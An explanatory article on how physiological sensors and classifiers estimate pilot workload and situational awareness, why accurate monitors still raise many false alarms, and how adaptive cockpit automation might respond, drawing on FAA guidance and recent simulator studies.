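# Machine monitoring of pilot workload and the risk to situational awareness

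## What are workload and situational awareness, and who does what in a modern cockpit?

Pilot state monitoring means estimating a pilot's condition (workload, fatigue, alertness or incapacity) from body signals, behaviour and flight data. Researchers in military and civil aviation hope to give these estimates to the aircraft, which could then simplify a display, offer advice or take over a task before the pilot has too much to do. In psychology, workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that current tasks take up, and situational awareness is perceiving what matters, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A system that lowers workload may also lower situational awareness, and this risk depends largely on what the pilot still has to do when the aircraft does most of the flying.

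### The two pilots

An airliner usually has a captain and a first officer. Those are ranks, and during a flight the two also divide the work into the roles of pilot flying and pilot monitoring. Either person can take either role, and they can swap mid-flight. *Flightpath Management* (2022), non-binding advice to airlines from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives a useful account of these roles.

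The pilot flying controls the flightpath, meaning the aircraft's course through the air and its energy (speed, height and available thrust). The pilot monitoring tracks the aircraft's state and instructions from air traffic control, checks what the pilot flying does, and does as many of the other jobs as possible, such as sending messages to the company. Both must know where the aircraft is and where it should be going, and both must be able to fly it by hand.

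All of this still applies when the autopilot is on. In the FAA's scheme, the pilot flying is still flying the aircraft, using the autopilot as a tool, and should avoid any task that would distract from flying. If the pilot flying has to do something distracting, they first hand control to the other pilot, who accepts it aloud after a short briefing on the aircraft's state.

The pilot monitoring also has a procedure for when the pilot flying makes a mistake. It begins with a callout, such as "one dot high" for an aircraft slightly above the correct slope to the runway. The pilot flying should answer and correct the error. If not, the pilot monitoring suggests a course of action and, in the FAA's example, takes control after two challenges without a response. The same steps catch a pilot who has missed a cue or become incapacitated without obvious signs. In *Windows into the mind*, a paper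 from the German Aerospace Center, Hamann and Carstengerdes describe the second pilot as an imperfect safety net, which proposals to fly with a smaller crew would weaken or remove.

### From flying to supervision

On a modern flight deck, an autopilot steers, an autothrottle sets the thrust, and a flight management system stores the route and guides both. In cruise, the pilots make few manual inputs and mostly supervise, watching the automation, checking its output and stepping in when it is wrong. Military flying is moving the same way. A UH-60 Black Hawk helicopter flew fully autonomously in 2022. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army report from November 2025, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues see pilots increasingly as supervisors of partly autonomous systems.

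According to the FAA, a pilot monitors the aircraft by comparing the instruments and the display of active autopilot modes with a mental model of what the aircraft should be doing, and acting on any difference. In one FAA example, a pilot changes the programmed route and expects a level right turn at constant speed. The aircraft instead rolls left, adds power and starts to climb, so the pilot disconnects the autopilot and autothrottle and flies back to the intended path by hand. A pilot who had pressed the buttons without forming an expectation would have had nothing to compare the left roll with. The FAA therefore advises pilots to keep "mentally flying the aircraft" while the autopilot or the other pilot physically flies it.

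Even small demands can interrupt this comparison. One airline required an announcement to passengers as the aircraft passed through 10,000 feet, just when a new radio frequency or altitude clearance was likely. It dropped the rule, which took one of the two pilots out of the loop at a critical point, meaning that pilot was no longer following the flight closely enough to take over well.

### Workload

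Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. Harder tasks take up more, and when no capacity is left, performance drops and errors follow. Workload depends on the person as well as the task, so an approach that takes up most of a new first officer's attention may leave an experienced captain with plenty to spare. It also depends on which tasks are done together. According to multiple resource theory, an influential account by the psychologist Christopher Wickens, two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same mental resources. Reading a chart while watching an instrument is harder than listening to the radio while watching it, because a pilot can't look at the chart and the instrument at once.

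Specialists still disagree about the exact definition of mental workload. *Human Mental Workload* (Longo, Wickens and colleagues, 2022) surveys the existing definitions and proposes another. For most purposes in the cockpit, it is enough to define workload as demand on limited capacity.

Performance can suffer when workload is too low as well as when it is too high. The region model, which the traffic psychologist Dick de Waard set out in 1996 for car drivers and which aviation researchers have borrowed, plots a person's performance against the demands of the task. At very low demand, the person is bored, attention wanders and performance is poor. At moderate demand, the person performs well with little effort. On either side of this middle region is a margin where performance stays good only because the person tries harder, by fighting off drowsiness at the low end or by working as hard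 as possible at the high end. Past the upper margin performance declines, and in full overload it collapses.

An overloaded pilot has no capacity left for a new event, and the FAA warns that busy pilots may fixate on a single task and talk to each other less. An underloaded pilot has spare capacity but has stopped applying it to the aircraft, and so responds badly to a sudden call to take over. Hamann and Carstengerdes report a general belief in aviation that a medium level of workload is best. "Belief" seems the right word, because the model describes the shape of a curve but not where overload or underload begins for a particular pilot on a particular day.

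Overload is hard to detect early because pilots can maintain their performance by working harder. A pilot close to overload can fly as accurately as one who is comfortable, so flight data alone may not reveal the problem until the pilot has no spare capacity left.

### Situational awareness

The usual definition of situational awareness comes from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, who in 1995 divided it into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. An invented example shows how they differ. An airliner is an hour from its destination with 4,600 kg of fuel, burning 40 kg a minute, when thunderstorms build up across its route. The crew must land with at least 1,100 kg in reserve and wants another 900 kg to reach a second airport if the destination closes.

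Perception is noticing the facts that matter, such as that the weather radar shows storms ahead, the fuel gauges read 4,600 kg, and flying around the storms will add 20 minutes.

Comprehension is working out what those facts mean together, and a pilot might read every gauge correctly and still fail to do it. On the direct route, the aircraft would have arrived with 2,200 kg of fuel, 200 kg more than the crew wanted. The detour burns another 800 kg, so it will arrive with 1,400 kg. That leaves its reserve intact, but it won't have enough fuel to divert to another airport.

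Projection means predicting how the situation will develop. The storms are drifting towards the destination and will get there at about the same time as the aircraft. Circling for ten minutes while they pass would burn another 400 kg of fuel and leave 1,000 kg, which is below the reserve. With comprehension alone, the pilot would discover this only over the destination, but projection lets them choose a different airport now, while several are still in range.

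Some critics of Endsley's model regard situational awareness as a label for several mental processes that do not divide neatly into levels. Others think it belongs to the crew and its instruments together more than to one person. The three levels are still the standard basis for measuring situational awareness, though, and they help show where a pilot's awareness has failed.

### How researchers measure them

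The most common measure of workload is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, how well they think they did, how much effort it took and how frustrated they felt. Each rating is out of 100, and researchers often just average the six. The scores are easy to collect and compare, but people give them after the task and for the task as a whole, so two minutes of near-panic in an otherwise calm ten-minute flight may barely change the average. Ratings also depend on memory and on what each person takes "high demand" to mean.

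Vogl and colleagues used the NASA-TLX questionnaire in an experiment with 24 Army aviators, who performed four tasks at once in a simple desktop simulation under four designs of automation. Average NASA-TLX scores for the four designs ranged only from 59.9 to 62.2, while average scores on the radio task ranged from about 41 to 77 out of 100. Radio performance alone is a poor measure of workload, but a gap that wide suggests that the designs differed in ways the questionnaire barely detected.

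Asking pilots about their workload during the task gives better timing. In the same experiment, a light and a tone prompted the aviators every 30 seconds to rate their workload from 1 to 10. However, these prompts are an extra interruption, and pilots tend to leave them unanswered when they are busiest.

A secondary task measures spare capacity more directly. The experimenter gives the pilot a small additional job, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on, and treats slower or missed responses as a sign that the main task is using more capacity. But the extra job adds to the pilot's workload, and the pilot may choose to neglect it or may keep up with it at the expense of flying. It also detects underload poorly, because a bored pilot may respond to the light promptly and have no idea what the autopilot is doing. Heart, eye and brain signals avoid some of these interruptions but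 have other problems.

The best-supported measure of situational awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers freeze the simulation at an unannounced moment, blank the screens and ask the pilot what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. In the storm example, they might ask how much fuel is on board, whether the aircraft could still reach a second airport after trying the first, and where the storms will be in half an hour. They score the answers against the true state of the simulation, so wrong answers earn no credit even if the pilot is confident in them.

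Comparisons across many studies have found little evidence for critics' worries that SAGAT tests memory or that its freezes disrupt the flying. Its clearer limits are that it can't be used in a real aircraft, which nobody can freeze, and that it samples only a few moments and covers only what the experimenter thought to ask. One of the projection questions Vogl and colleagues used was how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt. A pilot could reasonably ignore that and still anticipate well what the aircraft will do.

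The alternative is to ask pilots how aware they think they were. The best-known questionnaire, the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), covers the demands on pilots' attention, how much attention they had available, and their understanding of the situation. It is quick and can be used after a real flight. Its basic weakness is that people cannot report what they failed to notice. Ratings also tend to follow confidence, and pilots may overrate their awareness when things turn out well. In the Army experiment, the aviators' SAGAT comprehension scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.85 out of 1 across designs, while their own ratings of understanding stayed between 4.2 and 4.5 out of 7. The design with the best comprehension score had the lowest self-rating.

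SART is also a problem for studies of both workload and awareness because its usual scoring formula subtracts demand. A drop in workload therefore raises the awareness score even if the pilot understands no more than before.

### Kinds of automation

*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) sorts automated systems into three types, which differ in who adjusts the division of labour and when. With static automation, the division is fixed in advance. The paper includes a conventional autopilot in this group, since a pilot can switch it on or off but it does the same share of the work whenever it is on. With adaptable automation, the pilot chooses how much the system does, perhaps handing over more in bad weather and taking it back afterwards. This keeps the pilot in charge, but making the choice is an extra task at a time when the pilot is already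 busy. Adaptive automation changes its own share according to the pilot's state or the situation. In principle, it would take over tasks as workload nears the top of the workable range and return them as workload nears the bottom.

The line between static and adaptable automation is blurry, since switching on an autopilot is also a choice about how much to delegate. Adaptive automation is more distinct, because the division of labour can change without the pilot asking. Hamann and Carstengerdes give an example already in use, Airbus autopilots that change mode according to the phase of flight, but they know of no system in any aircraft that adapts to the pilot's state.

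Systems also differ in how much they do for the pilot. In the storm example, a system that informs might highlight the falling fuel figure, or sound an alert if the pilot had missed it. A system that advises might compare the airports in range and recommend one. A system that acts would fly the diversion and, in the extreme case of an incapacitated pilot, land the aircraft. Decision support covers informing and advising, where the pilot still decides. Any of these functions can be static, adaptable or adaptive, so a fully static system can fly the aircraft for hours, while an adaptive one might only hide some clutter on a screen.

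### Low workload, for two different reasons

Suppose two pilots are flying towards the same storms, each with the automation handling the route, and each would rate the workload low on the NASA-TLX. One has worked out the fuel, chosen another airport and has little left to do. The other stopped tracking the fuel half an hour ago because the aircraft seemed to be managing it. Only the second pilot is in trouble, but a workload measure alone could not distinguish the two, so an adaptive system that relied on one would respond to both in the same way. As Vogl and colleagues put it in the 2025 report, "reducing workload does not automatically preserve awareness". A claim that some form of monitoring or automation helps pilots therefore has to be tested for both how much it reduces their workload and how well they still understand the situation when it does.

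## Can a machine tell when a pilot is overloaded?

In a simulator, researchers can usually distinguish hard tasks from easy ones by recording pilots' brain activity and heart rate and averaging the results over several minutes and several people. To step in and help, an aircraft would need to detect overload in an individual pilot within about a minute. It would also need to distinguish overload from tiredness, heat, fear and physical effort, which change many of the same signals.

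### From sensor to estimate

Most monitoring systems follow similar steps to turn a body signal into an estimate of workload. In *Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit*, Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues (2026) carried out most of these steps with 14 airline pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator. They recorded eight kinds of signal at once, including electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity from the scalp.

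The sensor was a cap with 26 electrodes, sampled 500 times a second. The standard layout has 32, but six were left out to make room for eye-tracking glasses.

The second step is to clean the recording, because blinks, muscles and nearby electronics also produce voltages on the scalp. The researchers filtered out very slow and very fast changes, and the 50 Hz interference from the simulator's power supply. They then used an algorithm to split the recording into separate sources, and removed the ones that came from the eyes. Some of these decisions relied on expert judgement, which nobody can provide during a flight.

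The next step is to calculate features, which are numbers that summarise the clean signal. For EEG these are usually the signal's strength, or power, in different frequency bands. The main bands here are theta (4 to 8 cycles a second), alpha (8 to about 13) and beta (13 to 30). The researchers calculated theta and alpha power in overlapping two-second windows and averaged each over a five-minute block.

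A feature is hard to interpret without an individual baseline. Suppose one pilot's resting heart rate is 58 beats a minute and another's is 74. A reading of 70 is high for the first and low for the second, so the system has to measure change from each pilot's normal level. That level also drifts over a long flight, so a baseline taken before take-off may be out of date by the middle of the night.

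The last component is a classifier, software that sorts features into categories such as low and high workload. Its developers train it on recordings they have already labelled, usually by task difficulty. It can then estimate workload in a new recording every few seconds or minutes. Hamann and Carstengerdes point out that some machine-learning studies do not report whether participants found the "hard" task harder or did worse at it, and without that check it is unclear what the classifier detects.

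The A320 experiment compared averages across the group and used no classifier. Such averages can show that a signal contains information about workload, but not how often a system would correctly classify an individual pilot's workload.

### The signals and what disturbs them

EEG responds within milliseconds. The textbook pattern is that theta power at the front of the head rises with workload while alpha power further back, over the parietal region, falls. The likely reason is that harder tasks engage a network linking these two areas, which controls attention and working memory. Researchers often combine the bands into a single number, and two of these indices are common:

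engagement index = beta / (alpha + theta)

task load index = frontal theta / parietal alpha

Alan Pope and colleagues introduced the engagement index in 1995. It treats beta as a sign of active attention, and alpha and theta as signs of its absence. *Mental State Assessment and Validation Using Personalized Physiological Biometrics* describes the task load index, which rises when theta goes up or alpha goes down. Ratios are useful partly because they don't change when something, such as a thick skull, weakens all the bands equally. But theta is in the denominator of the engagement index and the numerator of the task load index, so the same rise in theta counts as both lower engagement and higher load. Part of the explanation is that researchers may measure theta at different places on the head. Still, it would be risky to treat the two indices as interchangeable measures of how busy a pilot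 is.

EEG has considerable practical problems. Hamann, van Klaren and colleagues (2026), in *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit*, list neck muscles, head movement, vibration and electromagnetic noise from the aircraft's electronics among the things that contaminate the signal. Wet electrodes give the cleanest signal but take a long time to fit, while dry ones are quicker to fit but noisier.

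Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures brain activity through blood oxygen. A source on the scalp shines light into the head, and a detector about 3 cm away picks up the light that returns. When part of the brain works harder, fresh blood flows in, so oxygenated blood increases and deoxygenated blood decreases. The two absorb light differently, so researchers can calculate both changes. Blood flow responds slowly, so fNIRS tracks the timing of brain activity less precisely than EEG, but it locates activity to within 2 or 3 cm and is less affected by electrical noise. Sunlight, G-forces, heartbeats and breathing all disturb the signal. In the A320 experiment, infrared light from the eye-tracking glasses may have interfered with the oxygenated-blood signal, so adding more sensors may not always improve accuracy.

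Heart rate is much easier to record. In that experiment, the pilots' hearts beat about eight times a minute faster on the hardest task than on the easiest. That difference is clear in a seated person in a quiet simulator, but standing up can raise heart rate as much. The researchers doubt whether the difference would still show under the physical stresses of flying a fighter or an agile helicopter.

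Skin conductance rises when a person sweats, whether from stress or a warm cabin. In *Mapping Multimodal Pilot Stress and Fatigue During Flight Sessions*, Chowdhury, Vhaduri and colleagues (2026) put wrist sensors on four student pilots during real training flights. One student's signal dropped out, probably because of poor contact with the skin. Skin conductance rose during the flight in the other three, but two of them had large peaks after landing, while they were pushing the aircraft back to its parking spot.

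Cameras can track a pilot's pupils, eyelids and gaze. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also respond strongly to light, which can change in a second when an aircraft flies out of cloud into sunshine. Blinking and drooping eyelids are better signs of fatigue than of workload. Gaze seems the most direct evidence of a pilot's attention, but it also changes with anxiety, lack of oxygen, experience and whether the pilot is flying or monitoring. A pilot can also look at an instrument without taking in what it shows.

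One proposed solution to that last problem is to make each instrument flicker at its own frequency, too faintly for the pilot to notice. Brain activity follows a flicker more strongly when the person attends to it, so EEG might reveal which instrument the pilot is processing. In a laboratory vigilance task, this response weakened before people's attention lapsed. Hamann and van Klaren's group see the method as a promising complement to eye tracking, but nobody has yet built a working cockpit system from it.

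The final kind of evidence comes from the aircraft, which already records the time, phase of flight, weather, radio traffic and any system failures, without the pilot having to wear anything. These records can't show how well the pilot is coping, but they can help explain an ambiguous body signal. Hamann and Carstengerdes suggest that if frontal brain activity and heart rate rise together just after a failure message, the cause is probably workload. The same frontal activity after hours of uneventful cruise is more likely to be a sign of fatigue.

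### Workload or fatigue?

That example reflects a difficulty in the two researchers' own results. They ran two experiments at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) to find a signal that changes with workload but not with fatigue.

In *Investigating mental workload-induced changes in cortical oxygenation and frontal theta activity*, Hamann and Carstengerdes (2022) tested workload in 35 students with no flying experience. The students sat in an Airbus simulator, listened to a series of compass headings and dialled them in while keeping the aircraft at the right altitude. At the easiest of four levels, they entered the heading they had just heard. At the next level they entered the heading from one step earlier in the series, and at the hardest, from three steps earlier. The task lasted about 40 minutes to limit fatigue, and the levels came in mixed order so that fatigue would not rise with difficulty.

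Frontal theta distinguished every pair of levels except the two easiest, and fNIRS every pair except the two hardest, so together they distinguished all four. At the hardest level the students still got about 80% of the headings right but took about three times as long to react to a change in altitude, which suggests they were neglecting one task to keep up with the other. The researchers think the fNIRS signal may have levelled off because the students were nearing their capacity. If so, a monitor that relied on it could stop detecting extra demand just as overload began.

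Parietal alpha did not change with workload at all, despite the textbook pattern.

Hamann and Carstengerdes (2023), in *Assessing the development of mental fatigue during simulated flights*, studied fatigue by having 31 people do one of the easier versions of the task for 90 minutes. The participants reported growing fatigue, although they kept getting over 97% of the headings right. Their parietal alpha rose during the first 45 minutes and then levelled off, while frontal theta climbed slowly throughout. fNIRS showed no consistent trend.

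Frontal theta rose in both experiments. A system that measured only frontal theta could detect that the pilot's brain was under greater demand, but not whether the cause was too many tasks or too many hours. The difference matters because taking work away might help an overloaded pilot but make it harder for a tired one to stay awake.

Alpha may not solve this problem. In these experiments it rose with fatigue and did not change with workload, but in many other studies workload lowers it, and the two effects can then cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rested pilot's alpha power is 10 units. Overload cuts it by a fifth, to 8, and fatigue then raises it by a quarter, back to 10. The pilot is now tired and overloaded, but a system that monitored alpha would detect nothing unusual and offer no help. Raphaëlle Roy and colleagues found in 2013 that workload classification became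 less accurate as people tired, and they proposed this cancelling-out as the reason.

Theta would still be high in such a pilot, so combining the bands should help. But other states also affect these bands. Lack of sleep tends to raise theta and lower alpha, which is the textbook pattern for workload, so a rested but busy pilot could be hard to distinguish from a sleepy one. Mind wandering raises alpha, and negative emotions affect frontal theta.

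Cancelling-out probably does not explain why alpha stayed flat in the workload experiment, since fatigue was low and the workload levels came in mixed order. The researchers favor another explanation: the students kept switching between the headings and the altitude, and frequent switching can raise alpha. That would be just as much of a problem in the cockpit, where pilots switch between tasks all the time.

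The 2026 experiment repeated the heading task with professionals. It again had four levels of difficulty, but lasted an hour and used many more sensors. These are the levels, from 1 (easiest) to 4 (hardest), that each measure could separate:

| Measure | Levels it separated |
|---|---|
| Pilots' own workload ratings | All four |
| Correct headings | 4 from all the others |
| Frontal theta (midline electrode) | 1 from 3 and 4; 2 from 4 |
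| fNIRS (deoxygenated blood, left side) | All pairs except 1 and 2 |
| Heart rate | 1 and 2 from 3 and 4 |
| Breathing rate | 2 from 4 |
| Skin conductance | 1 from 4 |
| Parietal alpha, gaze, skin temperature, blood pressure | None |

The most encouraging result is that theta, fNIRS and heart rate had all changed by level 3, when the pilots were not yet making significantly more errors than at level 1. A body signal would be most valuable at this point, because the pilots' extra effort still keeps the load from showing in performance data.

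The poor result for gaze may be due more to the task than to eye tracking. The pilots used only a few instruments, and these looked the same at every level. With 14 participants, the experiment could also have missed small effects. Although accuracy fell by 27 percentage points at level 4, the researchers judged that the pilots had experienced medium rather than extreme workload. These signals remain largely untested in pilots who are overwhelmed.

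fNIRS also did best at opposite ends of the scale in the two experiments. It failed to separate the two hardest levels in students and the two easiest in pilots. Perhaps the pilots simply had more capacity left at the top, but a designer could not assume that a threshold from one group would suit the other.

### How accurate are the classifiers?

Published accuracies range from barely better than chance to nearly perfect, and much of the variation comes from how researchers ran the test. *EEG-based workload estimation across affective contexts* cites a 1998 result in which Alan Gevins and colleagues identified workload with 95% accuracy from about 30 seconds of EEG. *An evaluation of mental workload with frontal EEG* reports 65% to 75% accuracy from 2.5-second windows. Longer recordings average out more noise but delay the estimate.

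A change of task can reduce accuracy even more. In *Assessment of mental workload across cognitive tasks using a passive brain-computer interface*, researchers calibrated a classifier on mental subtraction, where it distinguished work from no work about 96% of the time. They then applied it to five other tasks, including adding numbers, remembering sequences and mentally rotating shapes. Accuracy fell to between 63% and 69%, where guessing would score 50%. A pilot's work is a changing mixture of tasks, so these lower figures are probably a better guide to accuracy in the cockpit than the 96%.

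Classifier accuracy also varies from day to day. *Open multi-session and multi-task EEG cognitive Dataset for passive brain-computer Interface Applications* reports recordings of people in three separate sessions. The classifier averaged about 69% accuracy on a set of pilot-like tasks and 65% on a memory task, and its results differed between sessions.

Getting a classifier to work on a new person is even harder, because brain signals, pupil size and blinking differ between individuals. Developers can avoid the problem by calibrating the system for each pilot. Klaproth, Vernaleken and colleagues (2020), in *Tracing Pilots' Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling*, did this in an Airbus study with a short tone-counting exercise before the flight. They warn that EEG changes enough over time that pilots might have to repeat the calibration before every flight. A system that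 pilots could use without calibration would need a classifier that works on new people. The fair way to test it is on people whose data played no part in its development, because new minutes of data from the same people are a much easier test.

Adding sensors helps, but not reliably. In laboratory studies that combined EEG with fNIRS, Hamann and Carstengerdes found accuracies from 49% to over 80%.

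Gateau, Ayaz and Dehais (2018), in *In silico vs. Over the Clouds*, used fNIRS to distinguish two levels of memory load in 28 pilots while they flew, half in a simulator and half in a real aircraft. According to the editorial *Detection and Estimation of Working Memory States and Cognitive Functions*, the classifier did about equally well in both. This is good evidence that the sensor can work in the air, but separating two levels of a set memory exercise is much simpler than recognising overload whenever it arises.

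The wider literature has the same gap. *Real-Time Cognitive State Monitoring via Physiological Signals in Commercial Aviation* (2026) systematically reviews 28 studies on monitoring airline pilots for workload, stress and startle. It describes a range of promising signals whose validity varies, and identifies intrusive sensors and poor practicality as obstacles to everyday use. It calls for long-term studies of pilots in real operations. Without them, there is little basis for estimating how often a monitor would be right on an ordinary working day.

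### Can sensors measure situational awareness directly?

A pilot with a low workload can have good or poor awareness, so a system that estimated awareness would be more useful. It would also be harder to build, because workload is partly a bodily state, while a pilot's understanding of the fuel situation, for example, depends on whether their beliefs match the facts.

In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) tried to predict all three levels of awareness: perception, comprehension and projection. Their 31 participants, only seven of whom had ever flown an aircraft, did a NASA desktop exercise that combines watching dials, tracking a target, using a radio and managing fuel tanks. The researchers froze the exercise 12 times and asked 18 yes-or-no questions each time. They then tried to predict the scores from EEG, fNIRS, eye movements,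 heart activity, breathing and skin conductance.

The researchers measured success with Q², the share of the variation in unseen scores that the predictions account for. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores about 0. Their basic model scored 0.36 for overall awareness, 0.14 for perception, 0.26 for projection and 0.00 for comprehension. When they made a separate prediction from each sensor and combined them, comprehension rose to 0.29 and the overall score to 0.41. A version with only EEG and eye tracking had the best overall score, 0.48, but its typical error would still be only about 28% smaller than that of always predicting the average.

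These signals contain real information, because models trained on shuffled scores did worse than guessing the average. But the researchers tested their models on unseen moments from people already in the training data. A model could therefore do fairly well by learning who tends to have good awareness, without detecting when a given person loses it. The researchers also averaged each score with its neighbours to reduce noise, so the test scores overlapped with scores used in training. Both choices probably make the results look better than they would be for a new pilot. Smith and colleagues accept that the predictions may not yet be good enough to trigger help in real time.

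Li, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *The Investigation of the Captain's Neurophysiological Activation Patterns as Situational Awareness Loss*, tested 20 licensed airline pilots flying alone in a realistic simulator. They asked the pilots questions without pausing the flight and used response times to classify their awareness as high or low. When awareness was low, theta and alpha were weaker across the head. This difference between averages does not establish how reliably a system could spot a lapse. It also does not clearly match the workload findings, because lower theta would normally suggest less mental effort, while lower alpha would suggest more.

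A more modest aim is to detect whether a pilot has registered a particular alert. Klaproth and colleagues calibrated their classifier on 24 aircrew, who heard some sounds they had to count and others they could ignore. It identified the type of sound with 86% accuracy on average. Most of the sounds were of one type, so accuracy had to reach 78% to be significantly better than chance, and the researchers excluded three people for whom it did not. They then used the classifier in a simulated flight, alongside a computer model that predicted how each pilot would respond to alerts and radio messages. The model was right 72% of the time without EEG and 87% with it.

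That improvement in the flight result does not show that EEG can reveal which alerts a pilot has missed, because the scoring allowed EEG to raise the model's accuracy but never lower it. The model began by assuming that pilots would respond correctly. When a pilot did not, and the EEG suggested that the pilot had treated the sound as irrelevant, the researchers counted the prediction as correct. This recovered 15 of the 28 percentage points that the model had missed, but tossing a coin in place of the EEG would have recovered about 14. The tone-counting result does not have this problem.

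### Why an accurate monitor can still be mostly wrong

Even a classifier far better than most of those above would raise many false alarms, because pilots are rarely overloaded. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor checks a pilot once a minute over 600 minutes of flight, and the pilot is overloaded for 2% of that time, or 12 minutes. The monitor has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it raises the alarm in 90% of overloaded minutes, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it stays silent in 90% of the others.

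The monitor will flag about 11 of the 12 overloaded minutes, along with 10% of the remaining 588, or about 59. The pilot will be overloaded in only about 16% of the 70 flagged minutes.

Better sensitivity would barely help. If the monitor detected all 12 overloaded minutes, the share of correct alarms would rise only to 17%. Specificity matters more, and it would have to reach about 98% for half the alarms to be correct. A monitor with 65% sensitivity and 65% specificity, close to the accuracy that classifiers achieved on unfamiliar tasks, would produce about 8 correct alarm minutes and 206 false ones.

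One way designers can improve these odds is to require two alarms in a row. If the errors were independent, this would cut the 59 false alarm minutes to about 6, though the system would respond more slowly. But many errors would not be independent, since a hot cabin will usually still be hot a minute later, and a tired pilot will usually still be tired.

Flight context may help more. If all 12 overloaded minutes fell within a single busy hour of descents and approaches, a monitor that ran only during that hour would still catch about 11 of them, given the original 90% figures. It would raise only about 5 false alarms, so nearly 70% of its alarms would be right. But it would miss any overload that began unexpectedly in cruise.

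How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the system does when it detects a problem. Hamann and Carstengerdes think that detecting a general change in mental demand may be enough for a system that only informs the pilot, who can then decide whether anything is wrong. Frequent false alarms could still lead pilots to distrust the system or stop using it. A system that takes over tasks or lands the aircraft would have to determine what caused the change and whether the pilot can still fly, because a mistaken takeover could disrupt the flight and nearby traffic.

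## What does the system do when it detects overload, and does that help?

An adaptive cockpit system measures the pilot's state, estimates workload, and changes something when the estimate crosses a limit. It then measures again, forming a control loop like a thermostat's. In several experiments, people performed better or reported less workload with such help than without it. There is much less evidence that the help has to follow the person's state. The same help might work as well at random moments or all the time. Few of the experiments also measured situational awareness.

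### How the loop works

A hypothetical system scores workload from 0 to 100, takes over a task when the score rises above 70, and returns it when the score falls below 40. The pilot is flying towards the storms from the earlier example. Flying, radio calls and watching the weather add up to 50 points, and working out the fuel needed for each possible airport adds another 25. The total of 75 is above the upper limit, so the system takes over the fuel calculations and the score drops to 50. The system keeps the calculations because the score is still above 40. Twenty minutes later the storms are behind the aircraft and the score has fallen to 35, so the system returns the calculations. This raises the score to 60, which is below 70, so the pilot keeps them.

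With a single limit of 70, the system would take over the calculations at a load of 75, measure 50, and hand them back, which would return the pilot to 75. The task would change hands at every check until the storms had passed, and the pilot would have to keep track of who was doing it. The gap between the two limits, which engineers call hysteresis, prevents this, but it has to be larger than the load the task adds. If the calculations added 35 points, returning them to a pilot at 39 would raise the load to 74, and the task would go back and forth again even with two limits. A designer therefore needs to know roughly how much load each task adds, which varies from one pilot to another.

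Delay causes a different problem. Suppose the score is always two minutes old, because the sensor needs that much signal for a usable estimate, and a two-minute burst of activity raises the pilot's workload to 75. The system takes over the calculations just as the burst ends, when the pilot's other work has dropped to 25. With the calculations, the pilot would have had a comfortable workload of 50. Without them, the pilot has too little to do until the score reflects the drop.

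A workload score that responds slowly can also make the system take over too much work. If the system checks the score every minute and can take over several tasks, it might remove 25 points of work from a pilot at 75, read an out-of-date 75 a minute later, and remove another 25. It could wait after each change until the score has had time to respond, but then a pilot who needed more help would get it later.

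*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) lists alternatives to body signals as triggers: a critical event, the person's measured performance, a computer model of the person, or some combination. For example, an attack aircraft could switch on all its defences whenever a weapon delivery begins. Event triggers like this avoid the sensor errors described in the last section, but they work only for events that the designers foresaw, and they ignore how well the pilot is coping.

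### What the system can change

The mildest response is an alert. *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025) reviews several cockpit assistants, including the Flight Eye Tracking Assistant (FETA). FETA compares a pilot's gaze with the scanning patterns of 16 experienced airline pilots and calls out, for example, "check speed" if the pilot has not looked at the airspeed for an unusually long time. In a trial with five professional pilots in an A320 simulator, the calls drew the pilots' eyes to the neglected instruments. The system slightly increased workload and speed errors on the easier landings, but tended to improve heading accuracy and awareness on the harder ones. An alert is one more thing to attend to, and a spoken one can interfere with the radio. Schwerd and Schulte (2024) reduced needless alerts by using flight data to check whether it mattered that a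 pilot had not looked at an instrument.

A system can also simplify the display by hiding the least important information. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but the software has to predict which information the pilot will need. In the storm example, a simplified map might leave out a distant airport that seems irrelevant now but will be the best place to land in half an hour. The simpler display would make perception easier but projection somewhat harder.

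The system can change the medium of a message, for instance by reading it aloud instead of showing it on a screen. According to multiple resource theory, this should help a pilot whose eyes are busy and hinder one who is already listening to air traffic control. A single workload score can't distinguish these two pilots, so the system also needs data on what each is doing.

Advice is more intrusive, and an overloaded pilot still has to find the capacity to evaluate it.

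The system can also take over a task. CODA, an experimental assistant for air traffic controllers, has three modes: no automation, a light mode that does part of the work, and a strong mode that takes over whole tasks. It chooses a mode based on the controller's brain and body signals and on current and predicted traffic. It can handle the less critical aircraft itself, and the display lists which aircraft are assigned to the controller and which to the machine. In their review, Causse and colleagues, some of whom worked on CODA, report that it balanced workload and preserved awareness in simulations, but they give no figures.

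In the most extreme response, the system takes control of the aircraft, which Hamann and Carstengerdes reserve for a fully incapacitated pilot. They think a good assistant would have several of these functions and use whichever suits the circumstances.

All of this concerns overload. When the pilot is underloaded, the system should instead return work to the pilot or add information. A system that mistook one state for the other would make the pilot's actual state worse.

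### Four decades of designs

Puca and Guglieri (2024), in *Enabling Civil Single-Pilot Operations*, divide cockpit assistants into two traditions. The older, which comes from the military, compares the pilot's actions with what the task requires, while the newer tries to infer the pilot's mental state from physiological signals.

The military tradition began in the early 1980s with the US Air Force's Pilot's Associate, software meant to track the situation and the pilot's intentions and adjust the information and automation to match. According to Miller and Dorneich (2006), more than 15 major programmes in at least five countries later used this approach, at a conservatively estimated cost of $240 million. CASSY, an experimental assistant from the 1990s that descended from the same idea, inferred the pilot's intentions and warned of actions that did not fit the situation. Its military successor,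 CAMA, added agents for navigation, communication and threats, and intervened when the mission departed from its plan or workload peaked.

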